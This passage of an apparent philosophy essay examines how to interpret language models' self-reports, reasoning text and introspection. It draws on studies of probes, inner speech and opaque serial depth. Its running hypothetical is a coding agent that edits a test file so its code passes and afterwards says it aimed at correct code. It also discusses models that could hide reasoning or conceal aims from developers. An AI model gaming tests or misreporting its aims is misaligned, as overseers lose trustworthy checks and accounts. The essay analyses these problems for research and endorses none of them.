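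A model may be more consistent within a single conversation, because its earlier answers are part of its input. *What is it like to be a bot?* (2024) applies heterophenomenology to its author's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 in September 2023. When asked to sort the words of a short sentence by length, GPT-4 got the order wrong and said that it was confident. When the author pointed out errors, it apologized and made new ones. The paper concludes that GPT-4 did not keep track of its own output and had no stable world for an investigator to describe, and suggests treating its statements as fiction that it improvises with the user. The paper also counts as fiction GPT-4's reply when asked what it was like to be GPT-4, "My main function is to assist you". GPT-4 is now an old model, so these mistakes tell us little about current systems, but an investigator should check that a system can give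 consistent answers before compiling a world from them.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea of a played character in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). An assistant's hidden instructions typically describe a helpful character in conversation with a user, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. In their view, a range of characters fits the text at any moment, and the model doesn't settle on one. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen a particular object.

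The statement "My aim is to make the code correct" could be like "I have thought of an object". It would then be true of the character, as it is true of Hamlet that he wants revenge, and another run might produce a character with a different aim. The aim could still do harm, because an agent that plays a programmer who cheats on tests really does edit the test file. Shanahan and his co-authors make the same point about chatbots that play characters determined to survive.

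The intentional stance suggests attributing aims to whichever candidate makes the system's behavior easiest to predict. If a model favors the same outcomes in thousands of separate conversations, it makes sense to attribute an aim to the network, or to a character it plays nearly all the time. If the favored outcomes stay the same within each conversation but change from one conversation to the next, the aim belongs to the conversation. If they change from one reply to the next, there is probably no aim to attribute.

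### What investigators can do with a model

An investigator can restore the exact text in a model's context and run the model from that point a hundred times to see how much its answer varies by chance. This isn't possible with a person, who would remember being asked before. If a coding agent's stated aim is to write correct code in 98 of 100 runs, the investigator can treat that as its settled answer. If that is its stated aim in only 40 runs and the rest give various other aims, any single reply is weak evidence.

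Rewording the question is useful too. Dennett warns that an experimenter and a subject can unwittingly encourage each other's mistakes. He mentions Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. An investigator can look for such cues in a model's prompt by changing it one phrase at a time, as Šekrst did with her frames.

Investigators can also record a model's activations far more completely than anyone can record a brain. Dennett considered a similar situation when he worked with a group at MIT that was building a humanoid robot called Cog. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett (1994) explains that a bank of monitors could display everything Cog's control system did, but he expected the recordings to be almost as hard to interpret as brain scans. Cog would also keep redesigning itself as it learned,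 so its makers could no longer rely on knowing what they had built. He predicted that if Cog ever held robust conversations, its statements would rival the monitors as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling, and why.

When an audience member asked whether it mattered that Cog's internal states were visible, Dennett gave an example. Suppose the designers set Cog up to say "it's green" whenever it is in a certain state, and after some learning it says "it's green" in a state that only resembles the original one. The words may now mean something slightly different, and how Cog uses them may be the best guide to the change.

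The Cog project ended in 2003 without producing such a robot. The philosopher Robert Long says that Dennett's expectation does not carry over to today's chatbots. Cog would presumably have developed its own means of observing and reporting its states, without being trained on vast amounts of human talk about consciousness. A language model learns its words from human writing, so they may never have been connected to a state, as the designers connect them in Dennett's example before the learning starts. Long suggests that developers could make self-reports more trustworthy by removing incentives for models to say that they are or are not conscious, and by training models to report their own states. He thinks the second measure could be dangerous, since training a system to report conscious states might inadvertently make it conscious.

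### Checking denials against activations

A person's sincerity is hard to check, but an investigator can look for signs of a model's sincerity in its activations. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) did this for denials of sentience, by which they mean denials that there is anything it is like to be the system. They tested seven Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote about 50 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and asked each one about the model, about large language models in general and about humans. They also asked each question in a negated form.

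Next, they trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it took the true answer to a question to be yes or no. The simplest of these computes

$$p = \sigma(\alpha + \beta^\top a)$$

where $a$ is the list of activations at the end of the question, $\beta$ contains a weight for each activation, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights come from questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether humans can get bruises or whether language models can secrete digital pheromones.

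Such a classifier might merely predict what the model was about to write, so Kaiser and Enderby added copies of the training questions with an instruction always to answer yes or always to answer no. The model often writes the wrong answer on these copies, so the classifier can succeed only by detecting something other than the next word. The simple classifier was almost perfectly accurate on questions held back from training. Two more elaborate ones reached at most about 90 percent, and their results often changed with the instruction, so Kaiser and Enderby relied mainly on the simple one.

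The models answered that humans are sentient and that they themselves are not, and the classifier's results mostly matched their answers. The table gives the average probability of "yes" on the general questions, with the figure from the model's output first in each cell and the classifier's second.

| Model | About humans | About language models | About itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
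| Llama3.1-70b | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen3-32b always to answer yes, it did so almost every time, but the classifier's probability that it took itself to be sentient stayed below 0.35. GPT-OSS-20b gave "yes" a probability of 0.71 on questions about senses it lacks, such as hearing and touch. This may be because models sometimes took "you" to mean people in general. In its reasoning text, Qwen3-32b answered a question about smells by considering whether a person would notice them. An investigator who had listed the bare answers as beliefs would have concluded that the models believed they could smell.

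Kaiser and Enderby's study is a good example of how to apply Dennett's method to a model, since it separates what a model believes from what it merely writes. They describe their findings as preliminary and mention a conflicting 2025 experiment by Berg and colleagues, who suppressed activity they associated with deception and role-play and found that a Llama model claimed consciousness more often. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that this activity may have more to do with compliance with post-training than with lying. If so, suppressing it would change the model's belief, whereas Berg and colleagues thought it revealed a hidden one.

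Kaiser and Enderby describe their result as evidence against sentience in these models, which seems too strong. A model could learn from its training text that AI systems have no feelings, just as it learns that humans bruise, and the classifier would then label both beliefs sincere. Kaiser and Enderby themselves say that a model can be truthful without accurate self-knowledge. The classifier was also trained on lies that a prompt demanded, and it is unclear how well it would detect unprompted ones.

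An investigator could ask a coding agent the same kind of question, such as "Is it true that you were trying to make the code correct?" Chalmers thought probes were better suited to belief-like states than to goals, and this would be a probe for a belief about a goal. A positive result would be evidence that the agent's answer was sincere, but the answer could still be wrong about what the agent's choices favor.

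### The coding agent's world

Suppose an investigator applies the method to the agent that edited the test file. The data are the user's request, the hidden instructions, the project files, the reasoning text, the edit and the reply. The subject is this one conversation, since the investigator has not yet seen how the agent behaves in others.

The reply "to make the code correct" answers a direct question, so it is easy to treat as a report. The investigator records that, according to the agent, it was aiming at correct code. The record includes neither a wish to pass the tests nor a belief that the failing check is mistaken, although that belief would make sense of the edit. The stenographers could correct "reft to light" because they knew what the speaker meant, but here the investigator would be guessing. The investigator would do better to return the agent to the point just before the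 edit, ask it whether the failing check is right, and repeat this many times.

The reply may be true, if the agent also favors correct code on tasks where the tests miss a fault, or false, if it regularly leaves such faults alone. It could also be a loose description, as talk of rotating mental images may be. The agent might tend to produce whatever a finished job usually contains, including working code and passing tests, and "to make the code correct" would roughly describe that tendency. Even if the reply is false, it stays on the list, and the investigator still has to explain why the agent gave it.

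"The grader only runs these tests" is harder to classify because the agent wrote it before acting and addressed it to nobody. If the line is an assertion, the investigator can add a belief about the grader to the list and check it against the project files. But people working something out also write down guesses, suppositions and reminders, and Dennett's method gives no rule for telling whether the line is an assertion or one of these.

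## Reasoning text as inner speech

People make notes to themselves while they work, on paper or in their heads. If the coding agent's line "the grader only runs these tests" was a note of this kind, an investigator can use it to learn how the edit came about, even if the agent was not reporting anything.

### From talk with others to silent talk

In *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1934) argued that the connection between thought and word develops over time rather than being fixed from the start. In his account, children first use speech with other people, and in the preschool years they also begin to talk aloud to themselves about what they are doing. This talk later drops to a whisper or a mutter and then goes silent. It also gets shorter, because speakers needn't tell themselves what they already know. A child working on a puzzle might say "Fits" instead of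 "This piece fits".

Jean Piaget described children's talk to themselves before Vygotsky did, and thought it died out at about seven or eight. Vygotsky thought it "goes underground" as inner speech and remains useful for solving problems. He described a child who wanted to draw in blue but had no blue pencil, decided aloud to wet a red one so that it would look blue, and then did so. Another child broke his pencil while drawing a streetcar, muttered "It's broken", and painted a broken streetcar instead.

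The philosopher Daniel Gregory looked for Vygotsky's evidence and found little. Vygotsky mentions an experiment by the psychologist John B. Watson to support his claim that adults who think aloud sound much like young children talking to themselves. The most likely source is a 1919 textbook, but there Watson only mentions people who move their lips as they read and speculates that silent speech becomes abbreviated. He reports no such experiment. Vygotsky's own experiments with children appear in a paper of little more than a page, which omits the children's ages. He was dying of tuberculosis as he wrote the book, which may explain the poor references. Later researchers have largely confirmed the pattern he described, though with complications. In one study that Gregory cites, whispering and muttering rose from 13.4 percent at age five to 28.2 percent at age nine before declining.

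Gregory's other objection would stand even if all the evidence were sound. Vygotsky concluded that inner speech is the earlier talk without the sound. But children might instead stop talking to themselves and start imagining that they talk, which is a different activity, just as imagining a swim is different from swimming. The evidence fits both accounts equally well.

This second dispute matters little for language models, because their reasoning text is made of words, whatever inner speech is made of. The part of Vygotsky's theory that might apply to them is his claim that putting a problem into words for oneself helps to solve it.

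### What inner speech does for people

There is better evidence for that part. Fernyhough and Borghi, in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, review experiments in which people had to keep repeating words aloud, which makes inner speech difficult. Repeating words impaired their ability to reproduce a series of hand movements more than tapping marks in order did. In another experiment, people who repeated words while watching a video remembered less of it when they later had to build a model, such as a birdhouse. Results for sorting things into categories are mixed.

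Some people report almost no inner speech, yet they can evidently reason. The philosopher Cameron Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* cites a study by Nedergaard and Lupyan in which such people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not significantly worse at switching between tasks. Inner speech therefore seems to be a useful tool that people can often replace with another.

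Philosophers disagree about how inner speech relates to thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes several views, which can be combined. Peter Carruthers holds that a sentence in inner speech expresses a belief or judgment but is distinct from it. People may first learn what they believe by hearing themselves put it into words.

Wade Munroe thinks some reasoning depends on inner speech. Someone doing a sum in their head may recite "six" to remember a digit they have to carry. In the model of memory that Munroe uses, working memory stores only the sound, so the person has to interpret the sound as the number six before using it. Without the recited word, this piece of reasoning could not continue.

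Keith Frankish counts some inner speech as part of thinking itself. Someone invited to a party might wonder "What will it be like?", recall earlier parties, and say inwardly "Henry will probably be there". Henry is annoying, so the person imagines an evening with him and concludes "I can't face that; I won't go". Each sentence poses a smaller problem that automatic processes can deal with. Frankish also thinks that saying "I will go to the gym today" to oneself can be a commitment to go, not just an expression of a decision.

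These views differ on what an investigator can learn from a line of reasoning text. If the line only expresses a thought, it is evidence of a state that existed before it was written, but if it works like Munroe's "six", it is evidence about the steps that follow. If Frankish is right about commitments, and something similar happens in models, an agent that writes "I'll just change the test" may acquire that aim partly by writing the sentence.

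### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Psychologists who want to follow someone's reasoning can ask the person to think aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers can use what people say as data if they can explain how people come to say it. People who think aloud while working put into words whatever they are attending to in short-term memory. People who explain why they did something may need information they weren't attending to, which they have to retrieve or make up. Ericsson and Simon therefore warned that accounts collected afterwards are prone to forgetting and fabrication, and advised against instructions that invite subjects to theorize about themselves.

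Someone multiplying 47 by 83 on paper might mutter "three sevens, twenty-one, carry two", and this muttering is good evidence of what they are thinking. If we later ask why they started with the 3, they may just repeat what a teacher once told them.

By this standard, the coding agent's line about the grader is better evidence than its later reply, "to make the code correct". But the comparison with thinking aloud isn't exact, because a person who thinks aloud already has the information in memory. That person could presumably have gone on in much the same way without speaking, whereas a model may not be able to do so without writing out its reasoning.

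Psychologists disagree about how much speech changes thinking, even in people. Ericsson and Simon's *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) replies to a critic, Smagorinsky, who held that putting thinking into speech brings it to a new level of articulation. This view is easier to defend for a model, since what the model writes changes the input to every later computation.

Chalmers also compares reasoning text to human "thinking out loud", in which spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. He notes that thinking out loud often, though not always, gives some insight into how people reason, but that models' reasoning text is often inaccurate and probably leaves out a great deal. He sees even less reason to expect accuracy when the text is collected from a system that does not use it, because the text then plays no role in the system.

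### Why writing a step down adds computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of layers that each work on the results of the layers before them. The number of layers is usually fixed, which limits how many operations a model can do one after another before it chooses the next token. Reading activations at earlier tokens does not raise this limit, because each layer can read only those that earlier layers computed. A model can do more operations in sequence by writing tokens, because it feeds each one back into its first layer and runs through the layers again.

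Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 83 and writes out three lines:

| What the model writes | What it reads back | What it works out without writing |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 80 = 3,760 | 47 and 83, from the question | that 83 is 80 + 3, and that 47 × 8 = 376 |
| 47 × 3 = 141 | 47 and 83, from the question, and 80, from the first line | that 3 is left over, and that 3 × 7 = 21, so it must carry 2 |
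| 3,760 + 141 = 3,901 | 3,760, from the first line, and 141, from the second | that 6 + 4 = 10 in the tens column, so it must carry 1 |

The last column shows one plausible way to do the sum, but a model may use a different method internally. The model no longer needs the 47 or the 83 to write the last line. If someone changed 141 to 144 before the model reached that line, and the model was reading its own text, it would write 3,904. Researchers have run many experiments that alter or cut off reasoning text in this way. Without the first two lines, the model would have to complete both multiplications and the addition before writing the first digit of its answer. A large model might manage that for two-digit numbers, but not for arbitrarily long ones.

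Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove a general version of this argument. They represent a problem as a network of operations in which each result goes to the operations that need it. If the number of operations does not grow too fast with the size of the problem, some transformer can solve the problem by writing tokens, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. At each step, one part of the transformer retrieves the results it needs from the tokens already written, and another part computes the next result, which becomes the next token. The proof does not show that any trained model works this way.

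In "latent thought", a system feeds its activations back into itself without turning them into words, and can carry out independent operations at the same time. To add the products of two separate multiplications, for example, it could do both multiplications in one round and the addition in the next, whereas a model that writes tokens has to write the three results one after another. Writing has advantages too, since the random choice of tokens allows some kinds of estimation that latent thought cannot do. But extra computation does not require language, and a system that reasoned in activations could do a long calculation without leaving any text for an investigator to read.

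In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without an intermediate step that people can interpret. Any longer chain of dependent steps must pass through the text the system writes. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, calculated upper limits on this depth for the company's Gemma 3 models and published a tool that does the same for other networks.

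The result can depend heavily on what counts as readable. The model DiffusionGemma revises a stretch of text over repeated rounds instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's upper limit is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret what passes from one round to the next, but 1.1 times if they can.

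### A sentence that guides behavior

Buckner proposes treating a language model as one component of a larger system, alongside components for perception, memory and action. In that system, the model would play the part that inner speech plays in people. He thinks researchers are wrong to ask whether a language model by itself is intelligent or conscious. Models trained only to predict text lack, among other things, stable desires and memories that last from one conversation to the next.

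One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. In a simulated task, a person asked it to "move all the blocks into mismatching bowls". One component described the scene in words and added the description to the language model's input. The model wrote a sentence beginning "My goal is", followed by a list that put the yellow block in the blue bowl, the red block in the yellow bowl and the blue block in the red bowl. It then wrote instructions for moving each block, and another component reported in words whether each move had succeeded. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, it proposed a new goal, "find a lighter block".

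Unlike a report or a conventional reply, the "My goal is" sentence helps direct the robot here, because the system uses text that includes it to choose its next moves and judge whether it has finished. If someone rewrote the sentence so that the goal was to put the yellow block in the red bowl, the robot would probably put it there. But the original request also stays in the input, so the model could detect the conflict and return to the original goal. This is the strongest case I know of for treating a statement of an aim as part of what makes the system pursue it. It depends on the system's design, since not every system that writes "my goal is" uses the sentence this way.

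*Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?* (Mann and Gregory, 2024) tests an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind the first ChatGPT, which answered without writing any reasoning first. The paper defines inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. The model said that it had inner speech. Mann and Gregory then gave it tasks that people would normally do by talking to themselves. Asked for only the last word of its answer about the first man on the moon, it said "Armstrong". Asked for the last word of the second line of *Jingle Bells*, it said "Bells", though the correct answer is "sleigh". It answered correctly that "dog" rhymes with "log", but denied that "shorten" rhymes with the made-up word "lorten", claiming that their vowels differed while giving "o" as the vowel in both.

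They called this mixed evidence at best, and thought it extremely unlikely that any chatbot had inner speech. They also concluded that conversation is a poor test for inner speech, because a system that is good enough at completing text will give humanlike answers whether or not it talks to itself. The model is long out of date, so its mistakes are not evidence about current systems, but the conclusion about method still seems right. A current model can write out the whole line of the song in its reasoning text before giving the last word, and a researcher with access to that text can read it. This text has linguistic structure, and the model generates it and can access it, so the only doubt under Mann and Gregory's definition is whether it counts as internal.

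### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes a person in a room who has to solve a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person forgets everything since they came in. Between lapses they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, do some of the work in their head, and use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. A visitor who read the board might therefore misunderstand how they were solving the problem.

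A model is in a similar position each time it chooses a token. Levy and colleagues write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $S_k$ is the text after the model has added $k$ tokens, $\mathcal{M}$ is the computation that chooses the next token, and $\oplus$ means adding it to the end. Only the text carries information from one cycle to the next. In practice the software stores activations to save time, but it could recompute exactly the same ones from the text.

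In computing, a state is the information that a process needs in order to continue. It need not record how the process got there. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each is computed from all the earlier ones, so that

$$42 = 1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1$$

A program might need the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain how the program computes it. A second program could store 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead and subtract 10 from each number before using it. It would work just as well, but its stored numbers would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

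Researchers call reasoning text unfaithful when it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. This criticism may not suit reasoning text that serves as a state, meaning text that the model works with, because a state can be useful without describing anything. A bookmark helps a reader continue from the right page without recording how the reader got there. Similarly, the line "47 × 3 = 141" gives the model the number it needs without showing how it got that number. Even a false description could be a good state. If a model recalled 141 but wrote that it had multiplied the digits one by one, the result would be just as correct. For text used this way, it makes more sense to ask which later steps use it and what they take from it.

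Faithfulness still matters. If a company shows customers reasoning text as an account of how its model reached a decision, the customers are entitled to complain when the account is false. An investigator who reads the coding agent's text to find out why it edited the test file also needs an accurate account. Levy and colleagues point out that developers may want the same tokens to serve as both an efficient working state and an explanation for people, and that these aims can conflict.

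The Catalan example shows that words in reasoning text could have a private meaning, but not that they do. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering. They leave the question open, but also suggest that learning from enormous amounts of ordinary language may lead models to use words with their ordinary meanings. A model that has seen many worked sums, for example, is unlikely to store 141 as 151.

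### Where the comparison fails

In Vygotsky's account, children learn to talk to themselves from conversations they have taken part in, and this talk gets shorter as it becomes inner speech. A model learns mostly from what other people wrote for readers, such as solutions written for students, because silent speech leaves no text to learn from. Its reasoning text therefore tends to start out in full sentences, with phrases a reader would expect, such as "let's check". Some of these phrases may appear because worked solutions usually contain them, whether or not they help the model. So the behavioral reading may be right about some lines of reasoning text even if inner speech is the best comparison for others.

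Training could change the style of reasoning text. Levy and colleagues point out that when developers reward only the final answer, the reasoning text can take any form that helps to produce that answer. A model might then drop whatever only a reader needs, much as Vygotsky thought children do. That could make the text more useful to the model for reasoning but worse evidence for an investigator.

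Inner speech also fades within seconds unless the speaker repeats it, while a model's tokens stay in its input unchanged for as long as the software keeps them there. The coding agent could return to "the grader only runs these tests" hundreds of tokens later, and so can an investigator who has the record. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares reasoning text that a product hides from its users to the inner monologue people report when they reflect on their own thoughts. But the company running the model can read this text, so it is not private in the way inner speech is.

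The most important difference for questions about aims may be how much a model can do between one token and the next. People also do a lot without inner speech, but their memories and trains of thought continue while they are silent, whereas a model's progress carries over from one token to the next only through its text. Buckner describes experiments by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering. The transformers reached 94 to 100 percent accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without the dots. The dots contained no intermediate results, so they cannot have lengthened the chain of dependent steps as "141" does. They probably let the network do more computation in parallel, and nobody could have learned what it was computing by reading the dots.

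The computational argument therefore guarantees written reasoning only when a task needs a long chain of dependent steps. Fixing a complicated program may well need one, but deciding to change the test file instead may not. An agent whose training inclined it to make failing tests pass by any available means could act on that inclination without writing about it, since the inclination is in its weights and so is present at every token. If its reasoning text never mentions passing the tests, that is only weak evidence that it was not trying to pass them.

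## The statement as an introspective report

An agent that can pursue an aim without writing about it might still name that aim when asked. The introspective reading is attractive because the answer would then give an investigator information that the agent's reasoning text left out. Defenders of this reading accept that a model can also make up statements about itself from what people usually say, and they disagree about what a statement needs to count as a report.

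### A causal link to the state

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan propose a definition they call lightweight. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition leaves consciousness aside and doesn't restrict the kind of causal process. They apply it to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

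In one example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps to events in the network. For example, the rhymes in the opening lines did influence later rhymes. But Comșa and Shanahan do not accept the description as introspective. The training text contains many human writers' accounts of their work, and they think imitation of those accounts explains the description better than a causal link to what Gemini had done.

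The other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A model has no direct access to this setting and can't have learned its current value in training, because users can change it between conversations. When Comșa and Shanahan asked for an estimate, Gemini usually denied having a temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the model's reasoning about the sentence led to the report. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, though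 they did not measure how often the model was right.

### What an outsider could not find out

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and says "I have a fever", the report is accurate and was caused by the fever, but the person has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Similarly, anyone who saw Gemini's sentence about stampeding hordes could have guessed that the sampling temperature was high. Such guesses are also unreliable. Song and colleagues found that models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the actual setting.

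The thermometer case lacks privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains it with hunger. People know that they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while others have to infer it from their faces, their words or a measurement. The paper defines a language model as having strict privileged access to a fact when an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover that fact, but the model can, because its internal states encode it.

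Song and colleagues define introspection in an AI system as any process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computation or less. An unreliable process can therefore count as introspection, as long as outsiders would do worse with the same amount of computation. A researcher might learn the same fact by training a probe on the activations, but if that takes far more computation, the model still has an advantage. Song and colleagues require this advantage because asking the model has no practical benefit if any outside evaluator could reach the same conclusion with as little computation.

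If the coding agent explains its edit only from the record of what it did, the investigator has no reason to prefer its account to that of anyone else who reads the record. A correct statement made before the edit would be stronger evidence of introspection, because the agent would have less of a record to infer it from. Even then, an outsider who knew that such agents often edit tests might have made the same prediction.

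Researchers do not agree on what "introspection" means for a language model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists three requirements that different researchers defend, which are causal access to internal states, privileged access, and only reliable self-modeling. *Looking Inward* (2024) uses the word for self-knowledge that is neither in the training data nor inferable from it, such as knowledge of how the model would respond to a hypothetical prompt. Researchers also dispute whether models have privileged access at all, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) acknowledges.

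### Recognizing a state before describing it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria, each of which rules out a kind of statement that could be mistaken for introspection. The first two are accuracy and grounding. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails the first. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" may be right, but if it was trained to say so, it fails the second because the description does not depend on any inspection of its architecture.

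Lindsey's third criterion, internality, requires that the state influence the report inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model may notice from its own odd replies that a user has tricked it into dropping its safeguards. Reporting this is useful, but the report fails the criterion because another reader could infer the same thing from the conversation. Gemini's estimate of its temperature fails for the same reason.

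Lindsey's fourth and last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to have some internal representation of a thought as a thought, before or while it describes it. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate activations that push it toward the word "love". It begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the push makes it add "love". The sentence is accurate, it depends on the state, and the influence is internal, but the model had not recognized anything about itself until it finished the sentence. To look for metacognitive representation, Lindsey asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, since a push toward "love" does not by itself push a model toward "yes". He concedes that this evidence is only indirect.

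The table applies the three definitions to the same four statements. None of the researchers discusses every case, so some entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Statement | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a transformer-based language model", repeated from training | No | No | No |
| "My temperature is high", inferred from the model's own sentence | Yes | No | No |
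| "I am thinking about love", when a state only pushes the model to say "love" | Yes | Probably | No |
| "Yes, I notice an unexpected thought", when the model has registered one | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Someone investigating an agent's aims does not strictly need its statements to meet Lindsey's fourth criterion. If an aim caused the agent to write "to make the code correct", and agents without that aim wrote something else, the words would be good evidence of the aim even if the agent had never represented itself as having it. Having an aim is different from representing that one has it, as Chalmers's thermostat shows. The fourth criterion matters more for honesty. An agent that recognizes its own aim can choose what to say about it, and Lindsey warns that such a model might learn to conceal aims that its developers would not want.

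### How people know their own minds

Rival accounts of how people know what they believe and want lie behind these definitions. The philosopher David Armstrong defended the inner-sense account, on which introspection resembles perception. One process in the mind monitors another, and it can make mistakes, as eyesight can. Lindsey's criteria fit this account well, since they require a state, a separate recognition of the state, and a report that comes from the recognition. Sydney Shoemaker objected that people do not observe their own mental states as objects. In his view, as Zakharova explains in *Missing the Subject*, being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, provided that one has the concepts of that state and of oneself.

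Peter Carruthers thinks people learn about their own beliefs and decisions through self-interpretation, using the same ability they use to understand others. They apply it to their own behavior, circumstances, mental images and inner speech, so they usually have more evidence than an observer, but they still have to interpret it. Comșa and Shanahan say that their lightweight definition of introspection matches accounts of this kind. If people know their own decisions in this way, there is less reason to dismiss a model's self-report just because the model worked it out from its own text.

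The best-known evidence for self-interpretation comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In other studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the experiment guessed much the same influences as the participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had relied on common ideas about what usually influences people rather than observing the causes of their behavior. This is why their explanations came easily and sounded reasonable.

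A language model has read a vast number of such explanations, so it should be at least as good at producing them as people are. But Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their own sensations, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Their results therefore cast more doubt on a model's answer to "Why did you edit the test file?", which asks for a cause, than on its answer to "What are you going to do?", if the model has anything like a plan.

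A third account starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that someone who is asked "Do you think there will be a third world war?" considers armies and treaties, not their own mind. Alex Byrne made this into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe *p*. It is hard to go wrong by following this rule, because a person who applies it to *p* already takes *p* to be true. Philosophers call this account transparency, because people look through the question about their minds to a question about the world.

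A model could follow the same rule. To say whether it believes the failing check is mistaken, the agent would consider the check itself. Whatever inclined it to write "the check is mistaken" would also incline it to write "I believe the check is mistaken", without any inward observation.

Byrne extends the idea to wanting, where a person finds out what they want by considering, roughly, whether something is desirable. This extension is riskier for a model. When an investigator asks the agent for its aim, it may consider what would be worth achieving and reply "to make the code correct". That answer is true only if the same evaluation also guides its choices. Training might have inclined the agent to make tests pass by any means available, regardless of what it judges worth doing. The reply would then show what the agent would recommend to a programmer, but not what led to the edit. People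 have the same difficulty when they judge exercise worthwhile, sincerely say they want to do it, and never do.

### Settling an aim by stating it

All these accounts assume that the aim exists before the statement, but people sometimes form an intention only when asked about it. A man asked about his weekend may decide on the spot and answer "I'm going to paint the fence." If he then doesn't paint it, his friends will complain that he didn't do what he said, not that he was wrong about his intention.

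The philosopher Richard Moran calls a statement of this kind an avowal. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that people can speak for their own beliefs and intentions largely because it is up to them what to believe and intend. When asked what they believe or intend, they answer by weighing reasons, and the answer commits them to that belief or intention. He contrasts this with someone in therapy who becomes convinced, on the therapist's evidence, that she feels betrayed by her brother, although she sees no reason to feel that way. She has learned something true about herself, but she can only report it as she might a fact about another person.

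A model's statement could work like an avowal, because it becomes part of the model's input. If an agent writes "I will fix the program and leave the tests alone" before it begins, and its later choices depend on that line, then writing it helps make it true, as the written goal did for the robot moving blocks. In that case, an investigator would learn more by comparing how the agent behaves with and without the line than by asking whether the aim was already there.

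An avowal also requires the speaker to treat the earlier words as their own. Some models seem to distinguish words they intended from words someone else inserted, since Lindsey could make Claude models accept an inserted word as intentional more often by first injecting the matching concept into their activations. Yet Comșa and Shanahan point out that developers could give one model's conversation to any other model, which would continue as if it had taken part from the start. The new model might keep the promise about the tests just as well, whereas a person does not take on a stranger's intentions by reading the stranger's diary. If a model's statement is a commitment, it binds whatever system continues the text, and only while the text remains in the input.

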